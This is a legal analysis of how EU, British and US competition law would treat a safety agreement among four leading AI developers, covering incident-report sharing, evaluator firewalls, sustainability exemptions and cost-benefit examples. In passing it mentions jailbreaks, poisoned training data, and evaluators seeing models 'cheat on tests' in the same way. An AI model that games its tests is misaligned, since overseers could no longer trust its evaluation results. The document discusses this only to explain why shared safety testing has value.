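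AI developers share safety information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. As of June 2026, its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole 2026). The members signed an agreement to share information in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary and says the Forum worked out the scope with the members' experts and lawyers.

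Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the three kinds of information the agreement covers: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorized access; and "capabilities of concern", such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting autonomously. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members have shared all three, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The categories do not include prices, launch dates or computing budgets.

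Reports on capabilities of concern carry the most legal risk, because they could reveal to rivals how strong an unreleased model is. Felstead notes that very little about how the mechanism works is public, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether members report on unreleased models. The members evidently consider the law unsettled, since a Frontier Model Forum issue brief (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for responsible sharing.

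Sharing under the Frontier Model Forum's arrangement is voluntary. The Forum distinguishes this from incident reporting, in which a company typically notifies an authority within a fixed time. Clause A would make reports compulsory but send them to rivals. Developers would receive more warnings, since a company could not hide an embarrassing failure, but they would have less control over what information they disclose.

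In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI's tests included jailbreaks and false answers, while Anthropic's included flattery and willingness to help with misuse. Customers could read the findings too, which answers one of the court's complaints in *Todd*. The companies left out unreleased models, so neither learned what the other was about to launch. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain the omission, but a wish to protect trade secrets would explain it equally well.

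### A safer clause A

The four developers could borrow from both arrangements. A redrafted clause might read as follows:

1. A reportable incident is an event in which a model caused or nearly caused serious harm, or a flaw that could lead to such harm in other developers' models.
2. The report describes the flaw, how to reproduce it and any known fix. It omits prices, costs, customers, computing budgets, and the names and schedules of unreleased models.
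3. The developer sends the report to a clearinghouse whose staff work for none of the four. An antitrust lawyer there removes anything that item 2 excludes and forwards the rest within 24 hours.
4. Only safety and security staff may read the reports. They may tell colleagues that their own model has a flaw, but not what a rival's report revealed about its business.
5. Each developer decides alone how to respond and does not tell the others whether it will change a release.

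Item 5 keeps clause A separate from a pacing agreement, but it also means that a developer willing to wait if its rivals waited cannot learn from these reports whether they will.

The clearinghouse should also send its warnings to smaller developers. The 2015 Act gives outsiders no right to receive them, but a dominant group that kept urgent fixes to itself might face an antitrust suit.

### Evaluators who work inside several companies

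An outside evaluator with employee-like access may overhear a developer's launch date, and the evaluator's organization may also have staff at a competitor. If the organization passes one client's plans to another, it can become the hub of a conspiracy among its clients. Even without an agreement among them, the client whose plans leaked would have good reason to end the evaluators' access.

The most obvious precaution is to give each client a separate team, with its own files and no access to the others'. Lawyers use similar "clean teams" when merging companies need to examine each other's secrets before a deal closes. An evaluator who moves between clients should wait until what she knows is out of date, so a two-week break is too short if she has seen a release plan for the next six months.

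Evaluators also need less access than employees have. They have to see the model, its training records and the safety decisions about it, but they can usually do without price lists and sales forecasts. Release dates are harder to hide from evaluators, who must finish testing before the release, and an evaluator's schedule can reveal those dates to rivals. If an evaluator normally tests a model for four weeks before launch and tells one client that it is fully booked in May, that client may guess that a rival will launch in June. Reserving the same testing periods for every client each quarter, whether or not they use them, would reduce this problem.

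Keeping an evaluator's teams completely separate would lose much of the benefit of sharing an evaluator. Someone who has seen two companies' models cheat on tests in the same way may recognize a general danger that neither company would see alone. The evaluator could let a small central group compare technical findings from all the teams, provided that group never sees commercial plans. Each client could then check a draft of the findings for trade secrets, but should not be able to change the conclusions, before the evaluator publishes them or sends them to every client at the same time.

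These arrangements may require more people than a small nonprofit has. An organization with ten qualified evaluators could assign two to each of four developers and two to the central group, but a single resignation would halve a team. The organization would then be tempted to borrow an evaluator assigned to a rival developer, so the contracts should allow it to postpone an evaluation instead.

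## Testing a safety floor under EU Article 101

The four developers all sell in Europe, so their agreement may affect trade between member states and falls within Article 101. Their signatures prove that they agreed. If they had signed nothing, European law would give them less protection than American law does.

### Contact without a contract

Article 101 also covers a "concerted practice", which is coordination that falls short of an agreement. The EU's Court of Justice has held since the 1970s that each company must decide independently how to act on the market. A company may react to what its rivals do, but it may not use contact with them to remove uncertainty about what they will do next.

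In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), five Dutch mobile phone companies had met once and discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers. The Court held that a single meeting could support a finding of concerted practice, and that a company that stays on the market is presumed to use what it heard there. US law does not give plaintiffs this presumption. Under the EU rule, if one AI executive told three others over dinner that her company would release nothing before September, the other three companies would have to prove that they had ignored what she said.

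Public statements carry less risk. Under the Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, a genuinely public announcement by one company is generally not a concerted practice. There may still be one if competitors answer one another's announcements until they reach a common understanding. Amodei, Altman and Musk answered one another in September 2026, but none of them gave a date or a limit, so they revealed little about their next releases.

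The incident reports in clause A could also reduce uncertainty between rivals. European Law Blog's *Collective compliance at the expense of competitive uncertainty?* argues that a company's testing records may indicate its costs, and its compliance plans may indicate when it will release a model. The article also cites a ruling on Portuguese banks, in which the Court said that an exchange required by law does not infringe Article 101 if it affects the market no more than complying with the law already does. Clause A does not fit that exception, because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the authorities, not to their rivals. The redrafted clause A, which omits schedules and budgets, would therefore be safer in Europe too.

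### What the car makers agreed about AdBlue

The closest European precedent is a Commission decision of July 8, 2021, about diesel cars. Diesel exhaust contains harmful nitrogen oxides, and many cars remove them by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. More AdBlue can remove more of the gases, but it also empties the tank sooner. The size of the tank limits how clean a manufacturer can make the car without annoying its customers with frequent refills.

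Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, as Ashurst explains. They also agreed on a common estimate of average AdBlue consumption and exchanged commercially sensitive information on these points. The conduct lasted from June 2009 to October 2014, according to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021). Each manufacturer could then be confident about how far its rivals would clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum, which EUbusiness reports was known as "over-fulfilment".

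The Commission found a restriction by object, namely a limit on technical development. It had never before condemned a cartel for this alone, without any price fixing, market sharing or limit on output. The manufacturers also claimed that they had not carried out the agreement, but *Uncharted legal territory* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2021) points out that this did not help them, because a restriction by object is unlawful even if nobody implements it.

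The fines came to €875 million. Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021) gives Volkswagen's share as €502 million, after a 45 percent reduction for cooperating with the investigation, and BMW's as €373 million. Both also received 10 percent off for settling. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021). The Commission also cut every fine by 20 percent because its legal theory was new. Without that cut, the total would have been about €1.09 billion (875 ÷ 0.8). AI developers could hardly expect the same discount now that the theory is public.

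Because the case was new, the Commission also told the manufacturers which parts of their cooperation raised no concerns. The manufacturers could standardize the AdBlue filler neck, discuss quality standards for the fluid, and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it, none of which determined how clean a car's exhaust would be. By analogy, AI developers could design a common format for incident reports or build testing software together, provided each remained free to make its models safer than the others'.

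The European manufacturers, like the American ones in the 1969 case, allegedly held quality down, whereas a safety floor is meant to raise it. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, describe responsible development as an essential point on which AI companies compete. If they are right, a floor that lets developers compete above it is much easier to defend than the AdBlue agreement. The AdBlue decision still matters for clauses C and D, because it confirms that the Commission will treat slower technical progress as a harm even if prices stay the same.

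### Restriction by object or by effect

The Court identifies a restriction by object by asking whether an agreement's terms, aims, and economic and legal context reveal enough harm to competition, a test it set out in *Cartes Bancaires* (2014). Article 101(1) gives examples of forbidden agreements, including those that limit or control "production, markets, technical development, or investment". Clause D limits production, and clause C controls how developers invest their computing power. But an agreement on the list is not automatically a restriction by object, so an authority still has to prove a harmful object or effect.

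Clause D is at serious risk of being a restriction by object. In *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), Ireland's ten main beef processors planned to cut the industry's capacity by about a quarter, with those that stayed open compensating those that closed. The processors argued that they were rescuing an industry with too many slaughterhouses and did not intend to harm competition. But the Court held that the plan restricted competition by object, and that they could raise their justification only under paragraph 3. A court would probably treat developers who hold back models to prevent accidents the same way.

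The developers could reply that clause D is narrower. The beef processors intended to remove capacity permanently, while clause D affects only models that fail a test. The Court said in *Generics (UK)* (2020) that an agreement's benefits to competition can count at this stage if they are significant and certain enough to raise reasonable doubt about the harm. The developers could argue that common tests help buyers compare models. However, that benefit comes from clause B, and developers can provide it without promising to withhold anything.

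Calling clause D ancillary to a joint testing laboratory would help the developers less than it might in the United States. In *MasterCard* (2014), the Court held that a restriction is ancillary only if the main project would be impossible without it, not just harder or less profitable. Four developers can run a testing laboratory without clause D, even if some of them would then lobby for easier tests.

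An authority would more likely assess clause C by its effects, since the clause sets no limit on sales and a developer can buy more compute to comply. It would compare the market with and without the clause. In the earlier example, a developer that doubled its research compute could use 170 units for capabilities with the clause, instead of 190 without it. The authority would then have to show that losing those 20 units was likely to lead to worse models, fewer models or higher prices. The four developers' 95 percent share would make this easier to show.

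Clause B has the best chance of avoiding paragraph 1 altogether. Under the Commission's guidelines, a standard normally does not restrict competition if anyone may help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply with it, and outsiders can use it on fair terms. Clause B does not meet the third condition because the developers promise to run the tests. That promise does not make the clause unlawful, but it means an authority would examine its effects. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, competition lawyer Stijn Huijts similarly considers carefully structured talks on common safety standards possible so long as they do not keep competitors from entering or expanding.

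### The four conditions for clauses C and D

If clause C or D restricts competition, the developers have to prove that it satisfies all four conditions in paragraph 3. In *GlaxoSmithKline* (2009), the Court required convincing evidence that the claimed advantages are more likely than not.

**Efficiency gains.** That standard is hard to apply to rare disasters. If a model that fails the tests has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident, holding it back will probably prevent nothing. The developers should therefore present the lower risk as the benefit, and show that models that fail the tests are more dangerous than those that pass. For Clause C, a developer that moves 10 units of compute to safety work would instead have to show what the extra safety work achieves, for example how many additional flaws its researchers find and fix.

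**A fair share for consumers.** The customers harmed by an agreement must, as a group, benefit enough to make up for the harm. Suppose 10 million customers would each be willing to pay an extra €5 a month for a new model, and clause D delays it by two months. The delay costs them €100 million. If the clause prevents a leak of private data that would have cost one customer in 100 about €2,000, it saves them €200 million, so they are better off overall. They break even if the leak would have affected one customer in 200, and they are worse off at one in 400, where the clause saves only €50 million.

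The calculation leaves out people who are not customers. The Commission gives limited weight to benefits for the wider public in its guidance on sustainability agreements, but a developer worried about biological weapons could not confidently rely on those benefits. Clause C also gives customers no benefit if a developer merely relabels ordinary research as safety work.

**Indispensability.** Clause D and each of its terms would have to be reasonably necessary. The Commission would raise the same milder alternatives as an American court, such as publishing the failed test, and might also ask why the AI Act is not enough. According to Huijts, the Act requires evaluation and risk mitigation for the most capable models, but generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a model goes on the market. This gap is a stronger argument for an agreement about dangers during development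 than for clause D, which concerns models ready for release.

Clause C fits the gap better because it governs research, but its 15 percent figure is hard to defend, since some developers may need less to make their models safe. A duty to find and fix specified dangers would achieve more and let each developer choose the cheapest method.

**Remaining competition.** An agreement covering 95 percent of the market can still meet this condition, since the four developers can compete on price, quality and most features. The Commission once exempted an agreement among washing machine makers with more than 90 percent of sales. How often models fail the tests matters more than market share. If each developer's next model independently had a 20 percent chance of failing, the chance that all four would fail is 0.16 percent (0.2⁴). But similar models tend to share flaws, so one new test could stop every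 major release at once.

As written, both clauses would probably fail the indispensability condition. Clause D could pass with a narrow list of dangers, a repeat test and a fixed end date, but only if the developers had good evidence that customers benefit. Clause C would need a different kind of target.

### The block exemption for joint research

A block exemption treats a whole category of agreements as satisfying paragraph 3, so companies whose agreements qualify don't need this case-by-case analysis. The Commission's current exemption for research and development took effect on July 1, 2023, and runs until June 30, 2035. It covers companies that carry out research together or pay one another for it, and it generally requires them to give every party access to the results.

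Competitors qualify for the exemption only if their combined market share is 25 percent or less. The four developers are far above this limit, and even the two smallest have 30 percent together, so no two of them could use the exemption. The developers might argue that test software made by a joint laboratory belongs to a separate market for testing tools, where their shares are small or zero. The Commission could answer that better tests improve the AI models, so the developers' shares of model sales still count.

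The exemption also has two lists of forbidden terms. The more serious terms, called hardcore restrictions, include fixing prices, limiting output or sales, and stopping a party from doing its own research in unrelated fields. Any one of these removes the exemption from the entire agreement. Terms on the other list, called excluded restrictions, lose the exemption themselves, but the rest of the agreement can keep it. One example is a promise by the parties not to challenge one another's patents after the research ends.

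Clause D limits sales, and none of the regulation's exceptions seems to fit it. If a research contract included it, the whole laboratory would lose the exemption, so developers small enough to qualify should leave it out. An agreement outside the exemption may still be legal, but the companies have to assess it under the ordinary rules.

### Rules that serve a public purpose

Under European law, a public purpose can excuse a restriction in one other way. In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch Bar had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The Court accepted that the ban limited production and technical development, because a combined firm could have offered new services. But it found no breach of Article 101(1), because the Bar could reasonably have considered the ban necessary to keep lawyers independent and protect their clients' secrets.

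The Court extended this reasoning to sport in *Meca-Medina* (2006), brought by two swimmers suspended for doping. It asked whether the anti-doping rules pursued a legitimate aim, and whether the limits on competition were inherent in that aim and proportionate to it. This test would suit AI developers because they would not have to show that their own customers had benefited. They could rely directly on protection of the public, which the US Supreme Court refused to allow in the engineers' case.

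On December 21, 2023, the Court narrowed this route, holding in *European Superleague* and two other sports cases that the *Wouters* reasoning cannot justify a restriction by object. The parties to such a restriction can rely only on Article 101(3). A month later, the Court applied the same limit to minimum fees set by the Bulgarian bar. If clause D is a restriction by object, *Wouters* therefore cannot justify it.

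The four companies could still make this argument for clauses B and C, but there is also the problem that the successful cases involved bodies that regulated a profession or a sport, and four companies with a contract are not much like such a body. O'Keefe's proposed code of ethics for AI engineers would fit the precedents better.

Even then, the link to safety would have to be specific. Italian law once set minimum charges for road haulage, supposedly because companies that charge too little neglect maintenance and overwork their drivers. In *API* (2014), the Court agreed that road safety was a legitimate aim but found no adequate link between the minimum charges and safety. Limits on driving hours addressed the danger more directly. Clause C has a similar weakness, since a fixed share of compute is only loosely connected to how safe a model is.

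### Asking the Commission first

Developers whose agreement breaches Article 101 face fines of up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover, as Hua and Belfield note. If sales in the market total $50 billion a year and the developers sell nothing else, the maximum fine is $2 billion for the largest and $500 million for the smallest. For a company such as Google, the turnover of the whole group would count. Developers therefore have good reason to consult the Commission before they sign.

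The Commission has been publicly unenthusiastic about Amodei's proposal. Its technology spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered questions about it at a press briefing in September 2026. Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*, a Cypriot report, says he favored innovation that complies with the AI Act and said companies must prove their services are safe. He said he knew of no contact from Anthropic about pacing. Politis also reports that he ruled out bilateral talks of this kind, but Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*, a Turkish report of the same briefing, reports only that he declined to comment on possible contacts. Neither report quotes him on whether a pacing agreement would breach Article 101.

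*EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 2026) reports that Europe's top antitrust enforcer also raised concerns on September 17 about the need to regulate AI companies. The view in that headline is a problem for the developers, whose main argument is that competition makes AI more dangerous.

Constantin's conclusion that Europe has no waiver to grant is true of individual exemptions, which ended in 2004, but the Commission has two other tools. One is an informal guidance letter. Under a notice revised in 2022, companies can ask for one if their plan raises a new or unresolved question and an answer would be useful, for instance because the plan is economically important. A safety agreement among the leading AI developers should meet both conditions. In July 2025 the Commission issued letters on port operators' plan to buy electric equipment together and on car makers'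 plan to negotiate patent licenses as a group.

A letter protects the companies only if they described their plan accurately and the facts have not changed. The Commission generally will not fine a company that relied on one in good faith, but a letter does not bind the courts, so a customer could still sue for damages in a national court.

The second, stronger tool is a formal decision by the Commission that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, which governs enforcement, allows such a decision if the EU's public interest requires it, and national courts and authorities may not contradict it. But companies have no right to request one, because the Commission has to act on its own initiative, and it has apparently never used the power.

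A guidance letter is therefore the realistic option, and the developers would do best to ask about clause B and the redrafted clause A. Including clause D as it stands would give the Commission a signed description of what it may well consider a restriction by object. Before asking about clause D, they should narrow it and collect evidence that withholding a failed model leaves customers better off.

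## What the exemptions for sustainability agreements offer

Competitors in other industries have already agreed on minimum standards that benefit people other than their customers, mostly by protecting the environment or animals. The European Commission devoted a chapter of its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines to these "sustainability agreements". Article 101 still applies fully to them, so an agreement that restricts competition must meet the four conditions in Article 101(3). The chapter explains when competitors may bind one another to a minimum standard and how to count benefits to the public, the two things that drafters of a minimum safety standard most need to know.

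### Whether catastrophic AI risk counts as sustainability

The Commission describes sustainable development as society's ability to use today's resources "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". Its list of sustainability objectives, which it says is not complete, includes fighting climate change, upholding human rights, building resilient infrastructure and protecting animals.

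Developers could argue that preventing an AI catastrophe fits this definition. An accident that killed millions of people would hurt future generations, and an AI attack on power grids would threaten resilient infrastructure. The Commission also gives much the same reason for sustainability agreements that developers give for a safety floor, which is that producers and buyers harm other people without taking enough account of the harm.

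However, the definition starts from the use of resources, and none of the Commission's worked examples is about the dangers of a new technology. They cover cereal boxes, tropical fruit, clothing, fat in processed food, and washing machines. A developer would need to ask the Commission before it could be confident that the argument would be accepted.

If it refused, the same four conditions would still apply, so the developers would mainly lose a safe harbor for standards that is more generous than the ordinary one.

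### A standard that may bind its members

Clause B has a problem under the ordinary guidance on standards because the four developers promise to run the agreed tests. The sustainability chapter allows such promises. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Setting a standard for sustainability guidance* (2023) calls this a "step change" for companies that want to use standards. A standard must meet all six conditions below.

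| Condition | How clauses B and C compare |
|---|---|
| The procedure is transparent, and every interested competitor can take part | The four would have to let other developers help write the rules |
| Companies outside the agreement have no duty to comply | Met, unless the four press cloud companies to refuse untested models |
| Members may bind themselves to a minimum but remain free to exceed it | Met |
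| Members exchange no commercially sensitive information beyond what the standard needs | Met if only the auditor sees research budgets |
| Outsiders can use the standard on equal terms and adopt it later | Met if the tests are published and affordable |
| Prices do not rise significantly and quality does not fall significantly, or the members' combined market share is at most 20 percent | Depends on price and quality, because the share is 95 percent |

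Companies with a large market share can therefore still qualify. In one of the Commission's examples, breakfast cereal makers that together hold the entire market agree to shrink their oversized boxes. They qualify because packaging costs less and prices stay the same or fall slightly. The developers would find it harder to qualify. If clause B added $1 to a $20 monthly subscription, the price would rise by 5 percent, and the Commission gives no figure for what counts as a significant increase. Clause C could also reduce quality if moving compute to safety made models weaker.

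The safe harbor is called "soft" because the Commission can still act against a standard that turns out to harm competition. A standard that misses one of the conditions needs an individual assessment, but it is not unlawful for that reason alone.

The Commission looks favorably on monitoring, which helps the case for clause E. It considers a standard more likely to achieve its aim if somebody checks compliance, and it treats a monitoring system as evidence that the aim is genuine.

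Some terms would still restrict competition by object. The four developers could not agree to add the same $1 to their subscriptions, since competitors may not fix how they pass on the cost of a standard. They also could not directly pressure outsiders to withhold models that fail the tests from the market.

Clause D is harder to classify because the Commission says that competitors may use standards to phase out or withdraw unsustainable products, but excludes agreements that limit the members' output of those products. The two rules seem compatible if companies stop selling a bad version of a product but can still sell as much as they like of a better one. A developer that could repair a failed model and release it the next month might argue that clause D works this way. A pacing agreement that delayed stronger models regardless of test results would look like a limit on output.

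The chapter has had a mixed reception. Colangelo (2024) concludes that the Commission cautiously kept to its traditional position while considering broader kinds of benefit. A PYMNTS column (2023) reports that some companies publicly say the new guidelines discourage them from cooperating with competitors on sustainability at all.

Companies are liable under Article 101 for restricting competition even if public authorities encouraged them to do so, but not if the authorities compelled them. The "government mediation" that Amodei asked for would therefore not protect developers in Europe on its own. A treaty would be more useful, because the Commission treats an agreement as outside Article 101 if its only purpose is to comply with sufficiently precise requirements in a binding treaty. Developers could then agree with one another to run tests that the treaty specified without breaching Article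 101.

### Three kinds of benefit to consumers

A minimum safety standard that does not qualify for the safe harbor and restricts competition must benefit the customers it affects at least as much as it harms them. The Commission recognizes three kinds of benefit, and companies may add them together.

**Benefits from use** come from the product itself. The Commission's example is vegetables that taste better or are healthier because farmers used organic fertilizer. In AI, a model that leaks less of its user's data would provide this kind of benefit.

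**Benefits from concern for others** arise when buyers value what a product does for other people. Some shoppers pay more for a washing liquid that pollutes water less, even though it cleans no better. An AI user might pay more for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. Companies can measure this value by asking customers what they would pay, but the Commission warns that people do not always buy what they say they prefer. It also tells companies not to project their own preferences onto consumers.

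**Collective benefits** reach a wider part of society whether or not buyers care about them. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air, so their share of that benefit counts. European buyers of sustainable cotton clothing usually live far from the cotton fields, so the cleaner soil and water that result from using less fertilizer do not count as a collective benefit to them.

AI users are more like the drivers, because a catastrophe would harm them along with everyone else. But the Commission counts only the part of a collective benefit that goes to customers in the affected market. Companies must show that the benefit is likely, define who receives it, show that their customers largely belong to that group, and prove that the customers' share outweighs what those customers lose.

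The Commission also accepts that an agreement may be necessary to overcome a "first mover disadvantage", where one company pays to create demand for a greener product and its competitors then exploit that demand for free. Developers racing to release face a related problem, which could help them show why each company cannot adopt the floor alone.

### The washing machines that manufacturers gave up

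In 1997 European manufacturers agreed, through their trade association CECED, to stop making and importing inefficient washing machines. Energy labels ranked the machines from A to G. The manufacturers dropped most models in classes E, F and G after 1997 and most in class D after 1999. After other manufacturers joined the agreement, the participants had about 95 percent of the market, the same share as the four AI developers.

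The European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000, misprinted as 1999 in the Spanish title) describes the agreement's effects. Classes D to G made up only 10 to 11 percent of the machines sold in 1997 but covered 1,718 of the 2,730 models available in 1995. The Commission found that the agreement restricted competition by object, because manufacturers of efficient machines could be sure that the other members would not undercut them with cheap, wasteful ones. It nevertheless exempted the agreement until the end of 2001.

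Improving a machine to class C cost between €6.30 and €60, or 1.2 to 11.5 percent of the average selling price. Buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills in 9 to 40 months, and machines lasted 12 years on average. The Commission also estimated the value of the reduced pollution, pricing carbon dioxide at €41 to €61 a tonne. On that basis, the benefit to society would be more than seven times the added purchase costs.

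The Commission then wrote that these environmental results would give users a fair share even if buyers gained nothing individually. AI developers would quote that sentence, but it supports them less than it seems to. The exemption did not depend on it, because the buyers did save money. The 2023 chapter also counts only the part of the wider benefit that reaches customers. When the Commission reworked the case as an example for that chapter, it relied mainly on lower electricity and water bills and treated the environmental gains as an addition.

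The decision is more helpful on whether milder measures would be enough. Buyers could already read the energy label, but the Commission found that they ignored the cost of pollution when choosing a machine, so more information would not have achieved the same result. Developers could similarly argue that publishing a failed test would not be enough, because buyers may ignore it if the danger is to other people.

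To monitor one another, the manufacturers also each sent their sales figures to an independent notary, and competitors saw only totals for the previous year. The Commission found that this did not restrict competition. Clause E's auditor could handle research budgets in much the same way, as long as none of the four could work out a rival's plans from the totals.

The remaining difference between the washing machine agreement and clause D is whether a replacement is available. Every manufacturer had access to the technology for classes A to C, and the Commission expected efficient machines to replace the withdrawn ones. When an AI model fails a test, it is possible that nobody knows how to repair it, and customers would then keep using an older model until somebody finds out.

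### Better chickens and closed power plants

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) was less receptive to two Dutch agreements. One of them was the Chicken of Tomorrow, a 2013 plan by chicken producers and supermarkets to set a minimum welfare standard for all supermarket chicken. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Valuing sustainability* (2015), the birds would live 45 days instead of 40, with 19 to a square meter instead of 21, and would get more hours of darkness.

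Like clauses B and C, the standard was a floor, since any producer could treat its chickens better. It did little for the taste of the meat, so its value to buyers depended mostly on their concern for the animals. ACM estimated from a survey that shoppers would pay less for the improvements than the improvements would cost, and it concluded that the agreement did not qualify for an exemption.

ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* reports that, by the time of a later study, virtually all the chicken on sale came from animals kept in better conditions than the failed agreement had required. This is good evidence that competition can raise a standard without an agreement, and it supports the case for having developers compete on safety. But customers cannot easily compare the safety of two AI models the way they can compare welfare labels on chicken.

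The second Dutch agreement restricted output. Electricity producers planned to close five 1980s coal plants early, as part of a national energy accord with unions, environmental groups and the government. The plants made up about 10 percent of Dutch generating capacity. The producers' trade association asked ACM for its opinion, and ACM gave an informal one in its *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt*.

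ACM expected the closures to raise wholesale electricity prices by about 0.9 percent between 2016 and 2021, which would cost Dutch users €75 million a year. It valued the cleaner air as follows.

| Pollutant | Yearly reduction | Value per kilogram | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1.5 million kg | €9.40 | €14.1 million |
| Sulfur dioxide | 2.0 million kg | €5.40 | €10.8 million |
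| Fine particles | 0.1 million kg | €44.30 | €4.4 million |

The total is about €30 million a year, so users would have been €45 million worse off. ACM left out the 4.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year that the five plants would have stopped emitting. Under the EU's emissions trading system, power plants need a permit for each tonne they emit. If the plants closed, other companies could buy the unused permits and emit the same amount elsewhere. At €41 a tonne, the low end of the Commission's range for washing machines, the carbon would have been worth about €193 million a year, more than enough to reverse the result if ACM had credited it to Dutch users.

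AI developers have a similar problem if companies outside their agreement can reintroduce the risk it removes. Suppose that, under clause D, the four developers hold back a model that can design computer viruses, and an outside company with 2 percent of the market releases an equally capable one a month later. The developers' customers have then lost a month's use of a better model, and the public has gained at most a month's delay. To claim a larger benefit, the developers would need to show that no outsider is likely to catch up soon.

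The producers' consultants also disputed ACM's assumptions about fuel prices and the value of clean air. ACM replied that such estimates could be too high or too low, but that the companies had the burden of proof, so it could not resolve the uncertainty in their favor. It later responded to public criticism in *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*, explaining that it had not judged whether closing the plants was socially desirable. A pacing agreement that would benefit the public could likewise fail to qualify for an exemption if the developers could not prove its benefits.

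### The British rule for climate agreements

Since leaving the EU, Britain has applied its own competition law, which has an exemption much like Article 101(3). In 2023 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published the *Green agreements guidance*, under which it counts benefits more generously for agreements that help to combat climate change. For these agreements, the CMA may consider benefits to all UK consumers, including those who never buy the product. Slaughter and May quote the CMA's reason, the "exceptional nature of the harms posed by climate change".

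Other environmental agreements do not get this treatment. The law firm Travers Smith explains that they must still fairly compensate the UK buyers they affect. An agreement that protects both the climate and, for example, a river is a "mixed agreement", a category described in Stephenson Harwood's *A "green" light or a cautious approach*.

Cleary Gottlieb's *UK CMA publishes Green Agreements Guidance* compares the British and EU approaches. The Commission's chapter covers many more subjects, while the CMA is more permissive about climate. An AI safety agreement may fit the Commission's broad definition of sustainability, but the Commission would count only the benefit to customers. The CMA would count the benefit to everyone in Britain, but only for climate agreements, because it considers climate change an exceptional harm. An AI catastrophe could be at least as exceptional, so the same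 reasoning might apply to AI safety agreements, although the guidance does not extend this treatment to them.

Luther, a German law firm, notes that Austria has guidelines on sustainability agreements under its cartel statute, but a national statute cannot make an agreement lawful if it breaches Article 101. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, announced plans to align its guidance with the Commission's, according to Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements*.

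### The same floor under two rules

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on whose benefit counts. In this example, a safety floor adds $1 a month to what each of 100 million users pays for AI, or $1.2 billion a year in total. It cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident by 0.2 percentage points, for an expected saving of $2 billion a year (0.002 × $1 trillion). The harm from an accident would fall equally on one billion people, including the users, who would bear a tenth of it.

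If only benefits to users count, as in the EU, the floor fails because it costs users six times the $0.2 billion they gain. It passes if benefits to everyone count, as they do under the British rule for climate agreements, because the total benefit is $2 billion.

The accident would cost each person $1,000, so cutting its chance by 0.2 percentage points is worth $2 a year to each user, while the floor costs each user $12. More users would not change this if each still paid $12. But much of the cost of testing a model doesn't depend on how many people use it. If the total stayed at $1.2 billion and 600 million people used AI, each would pay $2 and break even.

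Users' concern for others could also close the gap. The average user would have to value the protection of everyone else at $10 a year, or about 83 cents a month. The developers could try to show this with a survey, as in the chicken case. But people would find it hard to say what a 0.2-point cut in a small risk is worth, and they might give nearly the same answer for a cut of 0.02 points.

The size of that cut matters even more than the choice of rule, as the table shows.

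| Cut in the yearly chance | Benefit to everyone | Benefit to users | If everyone counts | If only users count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 points | $0.2 billion | $0.02 billion | Fails | Fails |
| 0.2 points | $2 billion | $0.2 billion | Passes | Fails |
| 2 points | $20 billion | $2 billion | Passes | Passes |

The floor breaks even at a cut of 0.12 points if everyone's benefits count and 1.2 points if only users' benefits do, so the choice of rule matters only if the actual cut falls between those figures. Nobody can measure the actual cut, and expert estimates that differ by a factor of 100 could put it in either the top or the bottom row.

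If there are no data for a calculation, the Commission lets companies offer other evidence that shows a clear and more than marginal benefit to their customers, and it gives particular weight to reports by public authorities. But even a government institute's tests could hardly show whether the floor cuts the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 points or 1 point. If the Commission treats uncertainty as ACM did in the coal case, this uncertainty would count against the developers.

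The developers would have better evidence for ordinary harms, which happen often enough to count. Suppose one user in 50 loses $1,000 a year because a model leaks data or makes a costly mistake, and the agreed tests prevent 60 percent of these losses. The average user then saves $12 a year, and the floor breaks even without counting catastrophes. But savings from fewer data leaks could justify only tests for data leaks, not holding back a model because it can help design a biological weapon.

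## US guidance, advance review and existing statutory protection

The United States has no counterpart to the European Commission's chapter on sustainability agreements, and since December 2024 it has had no general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Developers can still learn something from the withdrawn guidelines. With more effort, they can also ask an agency for its view, register a joint research venture or persuade the government to sponsor an agreement.

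### The guidelines of 2000

The Justice Department and the FTC published the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* in April 2000 to explain how they would examine joint ventures and similar agreements. Their staff first asked whether an agreement was a kind that always or almost always raises prices or reduces output. They treated such an agreement as per se illegal unless it was reasonably necessary to a real integration, in which the companies combined money, staff or know-how to benefit customers.

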